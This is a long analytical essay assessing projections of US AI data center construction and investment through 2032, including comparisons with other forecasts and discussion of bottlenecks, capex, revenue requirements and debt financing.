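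Chip factories, gas generators and electricians with data center experience are scarce, according to the Technology Policy Institute's account of Greenstein's talk, and suppliers serve their existing customers first. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and they account for more than half of the capacity that Aurora Energy Research tracks. Amazon or Microsoft can probably get a turbine or transformer that a first-time developer can't, so established companies may complete a much larger share of their projects than newcomers do.

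Labor is harder to import than chips. In TechSpot's *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction*, Michael Guckes, chief economist of the construction data company ConstructConnect, says that once a project has hired every contractor in a state and its neighbors, "you just can't move physically any faster." A third of construction firms told their trade association that immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, and nearly a quarter said subcontractors had lost workers. Two-fifths had raised their bids because of tariffs on materials. Higher bids make fewer projects worthwhile but raise the cost of those that go ahead, so they could either increase or decrease total investment.

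Shortages mostly cause delay. Coface, a credit insurer, estimates that overloaded US energy infrastructure could delay $750 billion of projects by 2030, or about 18 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's 2025 price. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) also expect bottlenecks to slow construction without making the eventual buildout much smaller. They see a greater danger if many projects stall together, because investors would then question whether the revenue will arrive in time, and companies might postpone or shrink their plans. They think conditions in 2026 are closer to ordinary delay than to that outcome, but by a small margin.

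Inside Climate News reported in July 2026 that nearly every major data center project faces local objections over land, power or water. By November, economists were describing the backlash as a threat to US investment, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). When one county refuses a data center, the developer can often build it in another, so scattered opposition should affect where and when projects are built more than the national total.

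A statewide halt would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to pause new data center construction, EconoTimes reported in November. Texas had 6.5 GW under construction in the March data, about 18% of the national total. A pause on approvals would probably spare those sites but affect the ones due to open later, when Van Nieuwerburgh expects construction to be fastest.

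### How other forecasts compare

The International Energy Agency (IEA) considers the most aggressive scenarios for electricity demand less likely in the near term because energy supply chains and advanced chipmaking face bottlenecks and planning systems are under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). In the IEA's baseline, worldwide data center capacity rises from 97 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030. Its other scenarios range from 158 GW to 305 GW, according to Collyns (2026) in Econofact.

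In the yearly reconstruction of Van Nieuwerburgh's total, the United States adds 105 GW of capacity from 2026 to 2030, equal to 81% of global growth in the IEA's baseline and about half of global growth in its highest scenario. The United States now has a little over half of the world's capacity, so his projection fits the top of the IEA's range much better than the middle, although the two sources may define capacity differently.

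Most published spending totals are also lower than his, even though they cover the whole world. MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) reports that McKinsey estimates spending on AI data centers through 2030 at $5.2 trillion in a baseline case and $7.9 trillion in an accelerated one. Brookfield, an asset manager that invests in such projects, estimates $7 trillion over a decade in *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025). Morgan Stanley estimates $2.9 trillion through 2028, which TechRadar's *US hyperscalers set to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in just three years* presents as a world total. Lee and Greenbaum estimate $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031.

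Bank of America estimates spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion "by 2028", according to an EconoTimes report on the bank's note of 23 October 2026. The second number makes sense only as spending in 2028 alone. If it were a running total from 2026, spending would have to fall to an average of about $0.55 trillion a year in 2027 and 2028.

The last column below gives Van Nieuwerburgh's US spending over the same years, taken from the reconstruction and not from his paper.

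| Estimate | Published | Region | Period | Items covered | Total | His US spending, same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, baseline | 2025 | World | 2025–2030 | AI data centers | $5.2 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| McKinsey, accelerated | 2025 | World | 2025–2030 | AI data centers | $7.9 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | August 2025 | World | 2025–2028 | Data centers and IT equipment | $2.9 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
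| Brookfield | August 2025 | World | 2025–2034 | Chips, data centers, power, supporting technology | $7 trillion | $10.1 trillion by 2032 |
| Goldman Sachs (Lee and Greenbaum) | May 2026 | World | 2026–2031 | Computing, data centers, power plants | $7.6 trillion | $7.7 trillion |
| Bank of America | October 2026 | Apparently world | 2028 only | Construction and IT equipment | $2.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

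Much of the difference between the headline totals comes from the years they cover. Over Goldman's six years, Van Nieuwerburgh's total is $7.7 trillion, almost the same as the bank's. Using the shorter period also removes about three-quarters of the gap with McKinsey's baseline.

Adjusting for region has the opposite effect, because a world total should be much larger than a US total. If the United States accounts for half of world spending, Goldman's total implies $3.8 trillion of US spending, half of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the same years. His projected US spending is also 2.3 times Morgan Stanley's, 2.4 times McKinsey's baseline and 1.6 times its accelerated case. Differences in what the projections cover don't explain these gaps. Goldman includes power plants, which he leaves out, and bases its total on expected chip sales, so it should also include replacements for worn-out or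 outdated chips.

The cost per gigawatt doesn't explain the gap with Goldman either. Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for each GPU with its share of the server, 3 kW of power per GPU and a PUE of 1.2. They add $15 million per MW for the data center and $2,500 per kW for new power. On those assumptions, a gigawatt costs:

chips: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 3 kW × $80,500 ≈ $22.4 billion

total: $22.4 billion + $15 billion + $2.5 billion ≈ $40 billion

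This is almost exactly Van Nieuwerburgh's price, though it assumes cheaper equipment and a more expensive building. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $7.6 trillion would pay for about 190 GW worldwide, minus whatever is spent on replacing old chips. Van Nieuwerburgh expects nearly as much capacity in the United States alone, though over eight years instead of six. Brookfield expects only 75 GW of new AI capacity in ten years, but it seems to count a narrower class of data center, since it counts only 7 GW in 2024. The disagreement is mainly about how many gigawatts companies will build in the United States.

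Bank of America is the exception. Half of its $2.1 trillion is $1.05 trillion, close to the reconstruction's $1.2 trillion for 2028, though this is partly because it assumes a higher price of $49 billion per gigawatt, which implies somewhat less capacity. Its estimate is also the newest in the table. Three of the other four forecasters published theirs in 2025, before hyperscaler capex headed toward $800 billion a year, so their totals are weak evidence that Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is too high. But Bank of America's yearly figures end in 2028, and about two-thirds of the spending he projects comes after that.

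### The reply open to Van Nieuwerburgh

Van Nieuwerburgh could answer critics that his projection already allows for many announced projects failing, since he expects only about a third of the capacity on his list to open by 2032. If more projects are cancelled than he expects, ones not yet announced could make up for some of the loss. EconoTimes describes his capacity model as a possible path under its assumptions, and the investment total as a central scenario. Goldman's analysts likewise call their $7.6 trillion figure a scenario framework and not a forecast.

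This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he simply added up press releases. It doesn't tell a utility or a lender how likely the central case is, or how far investment could fall below it. Nor does an average completion rate show how uncertain the total is, because that depends on whether projects fail separately or together. Suppose there are *n* projects of equal size, each with a probability *p* of completion, and let ρ be the correlation between the fates of any two. The typical error in the overall completion rate, measured as a standard deviation, is then:

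√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*] )

With 1,000 projects and a completion rate of 57%, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points if projects fail independently, which would change the September total by about $0.3 trillion. With a correlation of 0.1, the error is 16 points, or $2.8 trillion. The number of projects and the correlation are illustrative assumptions, but many of the risks are shared. A transformer shortage, a policy change in Texas or a loss of confidence among lenders would affect hundreds of projects at once.

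The oversupply that Van Nieuwerburgh himself expects would be another such event. His total can still be right if the oversupply comes in 2035, but if it comes in 2029, most of the $10.3 trillion will still be unspent and developers will have little reason to spend it on schedule.

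## The case that construction will keep pace or go further

Many of the data centers due to open in 2027 already have walls, cooling equipment and electrical gear. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 60 GW of data centers under construction worldwide in October 2026. More than 24 GW of that is at just 40 campuses, all due to open in 2027 and most over half finished. Several hundred other sites are at an advanced stage.

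These 40 campuses alone would nearly supply the 25 GW that the investor Brad Gerstner expects worldwide in 2027, a number he called a hunch. He can be right only if many of them are late or very little else opens. If sites take 18 to 24 months to build and builders started today's at an even pace, between half and two-thirds of the 60 GW would open in 2027:

60 GW × 12 ÷ 24 = 30 GW

60 GW × 12 ÷ 18 = 40 GW

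Both results are above Gerstner's guess and below the 43 GW forecast he disputes. Construction starts have been speeding up, so more of the 60 GW may come in 2028 than this calculation allows.

The October article's headline uses a higher number, 50 GW, possibly because it refers to total site power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the database behind the forecast, measures critical IT capacity. At a PUE of 1.2, 43 GW of IT capacity needs about 52 GW of total site power.

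### How far to trust the count

The firm sells this database to hyperscalers, chip companies and investors. It covers more than 5,000 facilities, with forecasts to 2032. The firm has a reason to be accurate because customers risk billions on the data. But its articles also advertise the product, and outsiders can't check the full list of sites.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes the method. Software collects filings from thousands of local government and utility websites, and analysts compare them with satellite images. Chillers are especially useful because they show how much computing a building can support. In New Jersey, for example, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but images from mid-December showed workers still installing the chillers for the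 second 25 MW.

The firm's forecasts can differ from what companies announce. For example, it expects Oracle's New Mexico campus in 2029, although Oracle told investors that customers would get it in the first half of 2027. Over the six months to June 2026, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of the year changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for buildings that other companies lease out. The forecast was therefore stable, but it could still be wrong.

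Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that large operators can work around shortages of equipment and labor by ordering transformers before construction begins, buying from Chinese manufacturers, and using prefabricated sections that need fewer skilled workers on site. The bans on new data centers that the researchers examined mostly covered places where little construction was planned. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban that would have affected less than 5 MW, though a pause in Texas would have a far larger effect.

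### What the worldwide figures imply for the United States

A scenario in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), based on expected chip sales, suggests a way to estimate the US share of these worldwide figures. It puts 207 GW of 325 GW of new capacity, or 64%, in the United States.

Two other estimates cover only the United States. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect yearly additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, which would put 2027 at about 30 GW if the growth rate is steady. Goldman Sachs expects US data centers to draw 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027, using 70% of their capacity. That implies capacity of 59 GW and 94 GW, so about 36 GW would open in 2027.

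| Estimate for 2027 | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstner | 25 GW | 16 GW (at 64%) |
| SemiAnalysis, October | 43 GW | 28 GW (at 64%) |
| SemiAnalysis, June | | about 30 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | | about 36 GW |
| Reconstruction of Van Nieuwerburgh's total | | 17 GW |

Even Gerstner's guess therefore almost matches the projection for 2027. If only 60% of Goldman's capacity opened on time, the share its analysts expect over the coming year, the United States would still add 21 GW. At 64%, the US share of the 60 GW under construction is 38 GW, slightly more than the 36 GW that the reconstruction requires at this stage.

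SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. With steady growth between those years, the US would add about 236 GW from 2026 to 2030, more than twice the 105 GW in the reconstruction, and would pass Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW in the spring of 2030. But at his prices, the 84 GW added in 2030 would cost $4.2 trillion, about 11% of that year's GDP, which is very hard to believe.

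The forecast is also hard to reconcile with current spending. Filling 43 GW of IT capacity in 2027 would cost about $2.3 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, far more than companies seem likely to spend that year. One explanation is that SemiAnalysis counts capacity as delivered once the power and cooling are ready, as it did in New Jersey. Owners can install the computers, which account for two-thirds of the cost, later. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves warn that processors and memory may become the main bottleneck in 2027 and 2028. Finished buildings could then stand partly empty, and investment would lag behind the capacity delivered.

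### BloombergNEF's rising forecast

In July 2026, BloombergNEF forecast 194 GW of US data centers in 2035, up from 106 GW in its forecast seven months earlier. The December figure was 36% above the previous one, from April 2025, according to James (2026) in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. This implies that the April forecast was about 78 GW, so the forecast rose to about two and a half times that level in 15 months.

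The July revision was an increase made mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Some of those projects are speculative, so the increase is weaker evidence than construction activity would be. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Ohio Power's list of data center requests shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the company required data centers to commit money to them.

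Even after the July increase, BloombergNEF's forecast is well below Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. He projects 183 GW of additions from 2025 through 2032. Adding them to the installed base of about 50 GW, and subtracting the roughly 8.5 GW that opened in 2025 and would otherwise be counted twice, gives about 225 GW by the end of 2032. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, which implies about 148 GW in 2032 if growth is linear. Van Nieuwerburgh's total is about 50% higher. The July revision raised the 2030 forecast by 52%, so one more revision of that size would bring BloombergNEF's forecast up to his projection.

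BloombergNEF and Van Nieuwerburgh both appear to measure total site power. BloombergNEF expects hyperscalers' capacity to triple to 57 GW and everyone else's to grow nearly fivefold to 138 GW, which implies a starting point of 47 to 49 GW, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 50 GW. If BloombergNEF's forecast referred to IT capacity instead, its 194 GW total would correspond to 233 GW of total site power, roughly the level Van Nieuwerburgh's path reaches three years earlier.

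Van Nieuwerburgh's central case is much closer to BloombergNEF's upper bound than to its main forecast. The upper bound is the firm's chip scenario, which estimates how much capacity AI chip sales could fill if nothing else limited construction. In that scenario, the US adds 207 GW between 2023 and 2033, 63 GW more than in the main forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh's path would add at least 220 GW over the same period, but the two may be roughly equal because the chip scenario counts only AI servers.

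BloombergNEF's data on development times support Van Nieuwerburgh's decision to place 118 GW after 2032. Hyperscalers take 5.3 years to plan and build a data center, and other developers take 8.4 years. At those rates, a project that began development in mid-2026 would open in late 2031 if a hyperscaler built it, or in late 2034 if another developer did. Both times are getting shorter, which would bring some of the later sites forward.

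### Power without the grid

BloombergNEF estimates that the United States has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand to the grid in one year. At that rate, the grid would supply 80 GW of new capacity over eight years, and the other 103 GW in the projection would need power plants on site. In BloombergNEF's forecast, data centers need only 48 GW of on-site gas power by 2035.

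Developers have announced 124 GW of such plants, but BloombergNEF could identify target dates for only 56% of that capacity, about 69 GW. The projection therefore holds only if grid power arrives faster, the undated plants are built, or data centers draw much less than their maximum power.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think on-site power can fill the gap, and expect it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They reason that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips, so a company loses far more by waiting years for a grid connection than by paying extra for its own plant. Large gas turbines are in short supply, but developers have found alternatives such as fuel cells and piston engines.

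AI companies have made this easier by accepting more interruptions. Meta aims to keep many of its AI data centers available 99% of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year, and builds them without backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves roughly $1 billion per gigawatt. Even if half of all new capacity had its own power plant, the average cost per gigawatt would rise by only about 3% at Moody's price.

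### What companies are spending

The five hyperscalers' capex grew by about a third a year between 2020 and 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to double in 2026, to more than $800 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks four of the five, leaving out Oracle. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and most of them have raised their plans since January:

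| Company | 2026 capex, January guidance | 2026 capex, October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion below its July one because other companies delivered capacity to it late. This is a small sign of the delays that critics describe, but planned spending is clearly rising overall. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) expected the world's 14 largest listed data center operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026. Four companies now plan to spend almost that much by themselves.

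For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither gave a figure. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely for the four companies, which would be 37% above the middle of this year's range. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. These cover several years and aren't all capex, since they include energy, but they make a sudden stop less likely.

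Other companies are building too, and SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to reach 10 GW in 2027. Spending at this pace now exceeds the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### The path needed from 2027 to 2032

Comparing capex with the projection takes three adjustments. The following estimates are rough, and none of them comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

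- **Other uses.** Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. If the rest of Amazon keeps taking about a third, roughly 10% of the five companies' $800 billion goes on warehouses and other things, leaving $720 billion.
- **Other firms.** Bank of America's estimate of $1 trillion for worldwide spending in 2026 implies that companies outside the five add about $280 billion.
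- **Spending abroad.** At BloombergNEF's 64%, the US part of that $1 trillion is $640 billion.

The same proportions give $320 billion for 2025. So by the end of 2026, companies will have spent about $0.96 trillion of the $10.3 trillion, leaving $9.34 trillion for the six years from 2027 to 2032, or $1.56 trillion a year.

That average hardly depends on the adjustments. Some of the early spending pays for ordinary cloud computing and not AI. Removing a fifth of it for that reason would raise the required average only to $1.59 trillion. Counting every dollar of the five companies' capex as US investment would lower it to $1.52 trillion. Here are three ways to reach the total:

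| Year | Growth of 26% a year ($ trillion) | Equal yearly increases ($ trillion) | Doubling in 2027, then level ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 2028 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.61 |
| 2029 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| 2030 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| 2031 | 2.04 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| 2032 | 2.57 | 2.21 | 1.61 |

The first column provides the best argument for the projection. Growth of 26% a year is slower than the hyperscalers' average since 2020 and much slower than their growth in 2026. If US spending rose by 37% in 2027, in line with Fitzgerald's expectation, growth of 23% a year afterwards would be enough to reach the projected total. Reaching the October total of nearly $9 trillion would require only about 22% a year from 2027.

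The size of the later figures is a difficulty for this case. On the 26% path, US investment would reach 6.3% of GDP in 2032, and the five hyperscalers would spend about $3.2 trillion worldwide if they kept their present share. In Goldman Sachs's scenario, worldwide AI investment grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion a year. On all three paths, the United States alone would spend at least that much by 2030.

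### What the end of 2027 would show

In the table below, "off course" means no growth from the 2026 level. The figure for capacity under construction is based on the assumption that projects take two years to build, so it includes all capacity due to open in 2028 and 2029.

| Measure | On course | Off course |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity opened during 2027 | about 17 GW | 14 GW or less |
| US capacity under construction at the end of 2027 | about 46 GW | 38 GW or less |
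| US investment in 2027 | $0.8–0.9 trillion | $0.64 trillion or less |
| Worldwide capex of the five hyperscalers in 2027 | $1.0–1.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion or less |

Data center openings totaling 30 GW or more would suggest that SemiAnalysis is right and the projection is too low, provided the computers were also installed. Total installed capacity would be a less useful measure, because published counts of existing data centers differ by more than the gap between the two columns.

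A bad result in 2027 would be more informative than a good one. If US investment didn't grow that year, it would have to grow by about 35% a year for the next five years to meet the projection, reaching $2.9 trillion in 2032. Growth in line with the 26% path would be weaker evidence, because companies would still have spent only 17% of the $10.3 trillion by the end of 2027. The amount under construction is therefore the most useful of the four measures, since it indicates openings through 2029.

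## Whether revenue and finance could support the spending

If US investment grows by 26% a year from 2027, builders will spend nearly three-quarters of the $10.3 trillion after 2028. By then, owners and lenders will have a much better idea of what the early sites earn.

### What the data centers would have to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh applies a revenue test to the capacity built by 2032. It gives the yearly sales that the owners would need, once the sites reach normal operation, to earn 10% on their investment. The test ignores borrowing, so the 10% is a return on the whole cost, whoever puts up the money. EconoTimes reports a requirement of $3.725 trillion a year in the September version and these results for October:

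| October version | Cash margin | Equipment life | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | One-half | 6 years | $3.55 trillion |
| Lower margin | One-third | 6 years | $5.38 trillion |
| Shorter equipment life | One-half | 3 years | $5.7 trillion |

A cash margin of one-half means that half the revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs.

A short calculation, not taken from the paper, comes close to the central figure. It treats the investment like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that return the money and pay 10% on whatever is still outstanding:

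yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*]

Here *r* is the return and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts. For one gigawatt at 2025 prices, with a life of 20 years for the facility and its power connections:

equipment: $28 billion over 6 years ≈ $6.4 billion a year

facility and power: $13 billion over 20 years ≈ $1.5 billion a year

revenue at a 50% margin: 2 × $8.0 billion ≈ $15.9 billion a year

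For 188 GW, that comes to $3.0 trillion. But costs rise 4% a year, so with the opening dates in the yearly reconstruction, the average gigawatt costs 19% more than in 2025. This raises the total to just under $3.6 trillion, within 1% of the published figure.

The 20-year life is an assumption, but published results for other margins and returns support it. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) gives a range of $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion for the September model. When scaled to the September figure, the formula reproduces the low end with a 5% return and 67% margin, and the high end with a 15% return and 33% margin.

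Equipment accounts for about four-fifths of the yearly payment because owners have to recover its cost quickly. Cheaper credit therefore reduces the payment less than it would if the equipment lasted longer. If investors accepted a 6% return instead of 10%, the October requirement would fall only to about $3 trillion a year. Even with no return, owners would need $2.4 trillion a year to recover their money.

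### How far revenue has to grow

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI. Their combined revenue is about 2% of $3.55 trillion. Even if both companies had doubled their sales since then, it would be about 4%.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't earn all of the industry's revenue. Hyperscalers also sell their own AI services and use AI to place advertisements, but part of their cloud revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding everything together would count some money twice. A comparison with the hyperscalers' total revenue avoids this. They now spend more than 40% of that revenue on AI capex, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported by 董 (2026), in *AI“资本局*. If their capex is about $800 billion this year, their total revenue must be below $2 trillion. The new data centers would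 have to earn at least 1.8 times as much as these companies now get from shopping, advertising, software and cloud computing combined.

That requirement applies only once all of the capacity is open. Applying the same formula to the openings in the yearly reconstruction gives a requirement that builds up gradually:

| End of year | US capacity opened since the start of 2025 | Yearly revenue needed once mature |
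|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22 GW | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | 60 GW | $1.0 trillion |
| 2030 | 114 GW | $2.1 trillion |
| 2032 | 183 GW | $3.5 trillion |

The consulting firm Bain separately estimates that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion of yearly revenue by 2031 to support the computing investment now projected (reported in McGeever, 2026, *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*). Uses that Bain can identify today would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The rest would have to come from new products, robots, autonomous systems and other applications.

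Bain's figures appear to be worldwide. If the United States has 64% of the capacity, as in BloombergNEF's chip scenario, its share of the $6 trillion is $3.8 trillion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's result. Its share of the identifiable revenue is about $0.8 trillion to $1.2 trillion. In the reconstruction, the capacity open by some time between spring 2028 and spring 2029 would need all of that revenue. Sites opening later would depend on uses Bain can't yet identify.

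Such uses may well appear. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in about five months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If the two companies' combined $72 billion doubled every year, it would reach $3.55 trillion in five to six years, around the time the projection ends. But growth usually slows as a business gets larger, and $3.55 trillion would be about 9% of US GDP in 2032, although some of the customers would be abroad.

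For a company, one more site is much easier to justify than the whole buildout. The formula requires about 39 cents of revenue a year for each dollar invested. At the rental prices that Carpinelli and colleagues collected, a fully occupied rack brings in roughly $1.50 to $2.20 a year for each dollar it costs. Prices could fall by almost three-quarters and the rack would still bring in enough revenue. Large customers pay less than the quoted prices, but those prices help explain why companies keep building when total revenue is far below what the whole buildout needs.

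Each company can reasonably expect to fill its own site at current prices, but together they may build enough to lower those prices. Van Nieuwerburgh writes, in a passage quoted by EconoTimes, that today's shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens." The first sign of a revenue shortfall would therefore probably be falling rents, which might not appear until a great deal of new capacity had opened.

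### When capex exceeds cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the hyperscalers will spend $800.5 billion on capex in 2026 and generate $707.1 billion in operating cash flow, the cash their businesses produce before any investment. That leaves a gap of $93.4 billion, as EconoTimes reports. The capex figure includes spending unrelated to AI but excludes data centers that the companies lease, so it doesn't directly measure what AI costs them.

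Not every forecaster expects capex to exceed operating cash flow in 2026. Arete Research, a London firm, expects capex to take nearly all of hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). For 2027, Morgan Stanley expects more than $1.2 trillion of capex, compared with about $1 trillion of operating cash flow.

S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in December that, after the latest results, analysts had raised their forecasts of the five companies' capex for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion, but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion. Capex is now expected to take all of the companies' operating cash flow over those three years, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). The S&P researchers still distinguish this boom from the dot-com one because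 companies have funded it from operating cash flow and not with debt, but that distinction will weaken if the forecasts are right.

A gap of $93 billion is manageable for companies of this size. Google closed its own gap by ending share buybacks, which had cost more than $60 billion a year, and by selling $50 billion of new stock in the second quarter of 2026. It cannot free up more money by ending buybacks again. Hyperscalers have also turned to the bond market. According to Morgan Stanley, their share of bond borrowing by financially strong companies outside the financial sector rose from 2% in 2025 to 19% so far in 2026.

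The gap would become much harder to manage later in the projection. On the path with 26% growth, the five companies' worldwide capex would reach about $3.2 trillion in 2032. To fund this themselves, they would need to increase operating cash flow by 29% a year for six years, and most of the increase would presumably have to come from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with capex. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 corresponds to a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This figure reflects what companies are betting on and doesn't show that the bet will pay off.

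### Leases, joint ventures and private credit

Hyperscalers can also have another company borrow the money. With a lease, a developer raises the money for the data center and the hyperscaler pays rent. In a joint venture, a separate company owns the site and borrows against it, and the hyperscaler keeps a stake. Much of the money comes from private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market.

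Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites Morgan Stanley's view that outside investors would supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion it projected for 2025 to 2028. About 40% of the total would be debt, including some $800 billion of private credit. If debt also covered 40% of the $9.34 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires from 2027 to 2032, lenders would have to provide $3.7 trillion. 许 reports that, by Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, such financing structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt so far.

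Meta financed its Hyperion data center through a joint venture, selling 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58% interest against roughly $30 billion of assets. That rate is at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. Under current accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears as a debt on Meta's balance sheet.

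The lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and only indirectly on what Hyperion earns from AI. Weak AI revenue in 2028 probably wouldn't stop the construction, because the venture already has its $27 billion. But Meta could install less of the $58 billion of computing equipment, or install it later, so a revenue shortfall could cut investment sharply even at sites whose buildings are fully funded.

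### Whether lenders will keep lending

Aldasoro and colleagues described a shift "from cash flows to debt" in the subtitle of their January bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements. In August, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. It cited Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion construction program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the program.

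The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the deal buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which doesn't have Broadcom's support, pays 8.5%. Lenders also provided $15.2 billion for five data centers, with Google backing part of the rent.

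The program is good evidence that lenders will finance a young company's computing before its revenue has caught up, but weaker evidence that they would do so on Anthropic's credit alone, since only $4.5 billion of the chip debt lacks a Broadcom guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW through 2028. On the terms of the first deal, that would mean about $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom liable for up to $580 billion. Its liability would fall as customers paid their rent, but lenders would have to judge whether Broadcom could honor guarantees that large.

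Epoch AI's argument also covers only the near term and depends on AI companies and their market continuing to grow. If the companies' revenue fell short of expectations, lenders would doubt both the tenants' ability to pay and the resale value of the chips. Lenders could then stop lending just when companies needed to borrow to cover the shortfall.

High leverage would make lenders quicker to react. According to 许, a 10% fall in the cash flow of a project with 90% debt can wipe out the owners' stake, and a larger fall starts to cause losses for the lenders. After a few such losses, lenders would probably ask owners to put in more of their own money before financing the next site.

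### When a shortfall would stop the spending

A shortfall probably wouldn't change much in 2027. Many sites already have their financing, and analysts are still raising their capex forecasts. Hyperscalers and Nvidia have also committed to $1.1 trillion of payments on leases that haven't started yet, according to 董. Commitments like these keep construction going for a while after the reasons for it have weakened. Morgan Stanley warns that if supply catches up with demand early, the companies may have to renegotiate or pay for capacity they don't need.

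The risk is greater from 2028. By then, on the Bain figures, new capacity would be using up the revenue from identifiable uses, and the hyperscalers would have had no spare cash flow for three years. Analysts' forecasts are already somewhat below the projection. 金融界 reports that analysts expect the five companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which implies about $4.6 trillion of US investment after the earlier adjustments for other uses, other firms and spending abroad. The path with 26% growth requires $5.4 trillion over the same years.

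The next table shows how much the timing matters. Each row follows that path until the date given. The figures are new calculations, not Van Nieuwerburgh's.

| What happens to US investment | Total, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a year continues | $10.3 trillion |
| Halves after 2030 | $7.3 trillion |
| Stops growing after 2028 | $6.9 trillion |
| Halves after 2028 | $4.8 trillion |
| Five hyperscalers build from cash flow alone after 2028, others stop | $4.4 trillion |

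In the last row's scenario, all outside finance disappears and the hyperscalers' operating cash flow stays at its 2026 level. The hyperscalers could still invest about $0.4 trillion a year in US data centers, because most of their cash comes from established businesses. A credit crisis would therefore be unlikely to stop construction, but spending would not reach $10.3 trillion.

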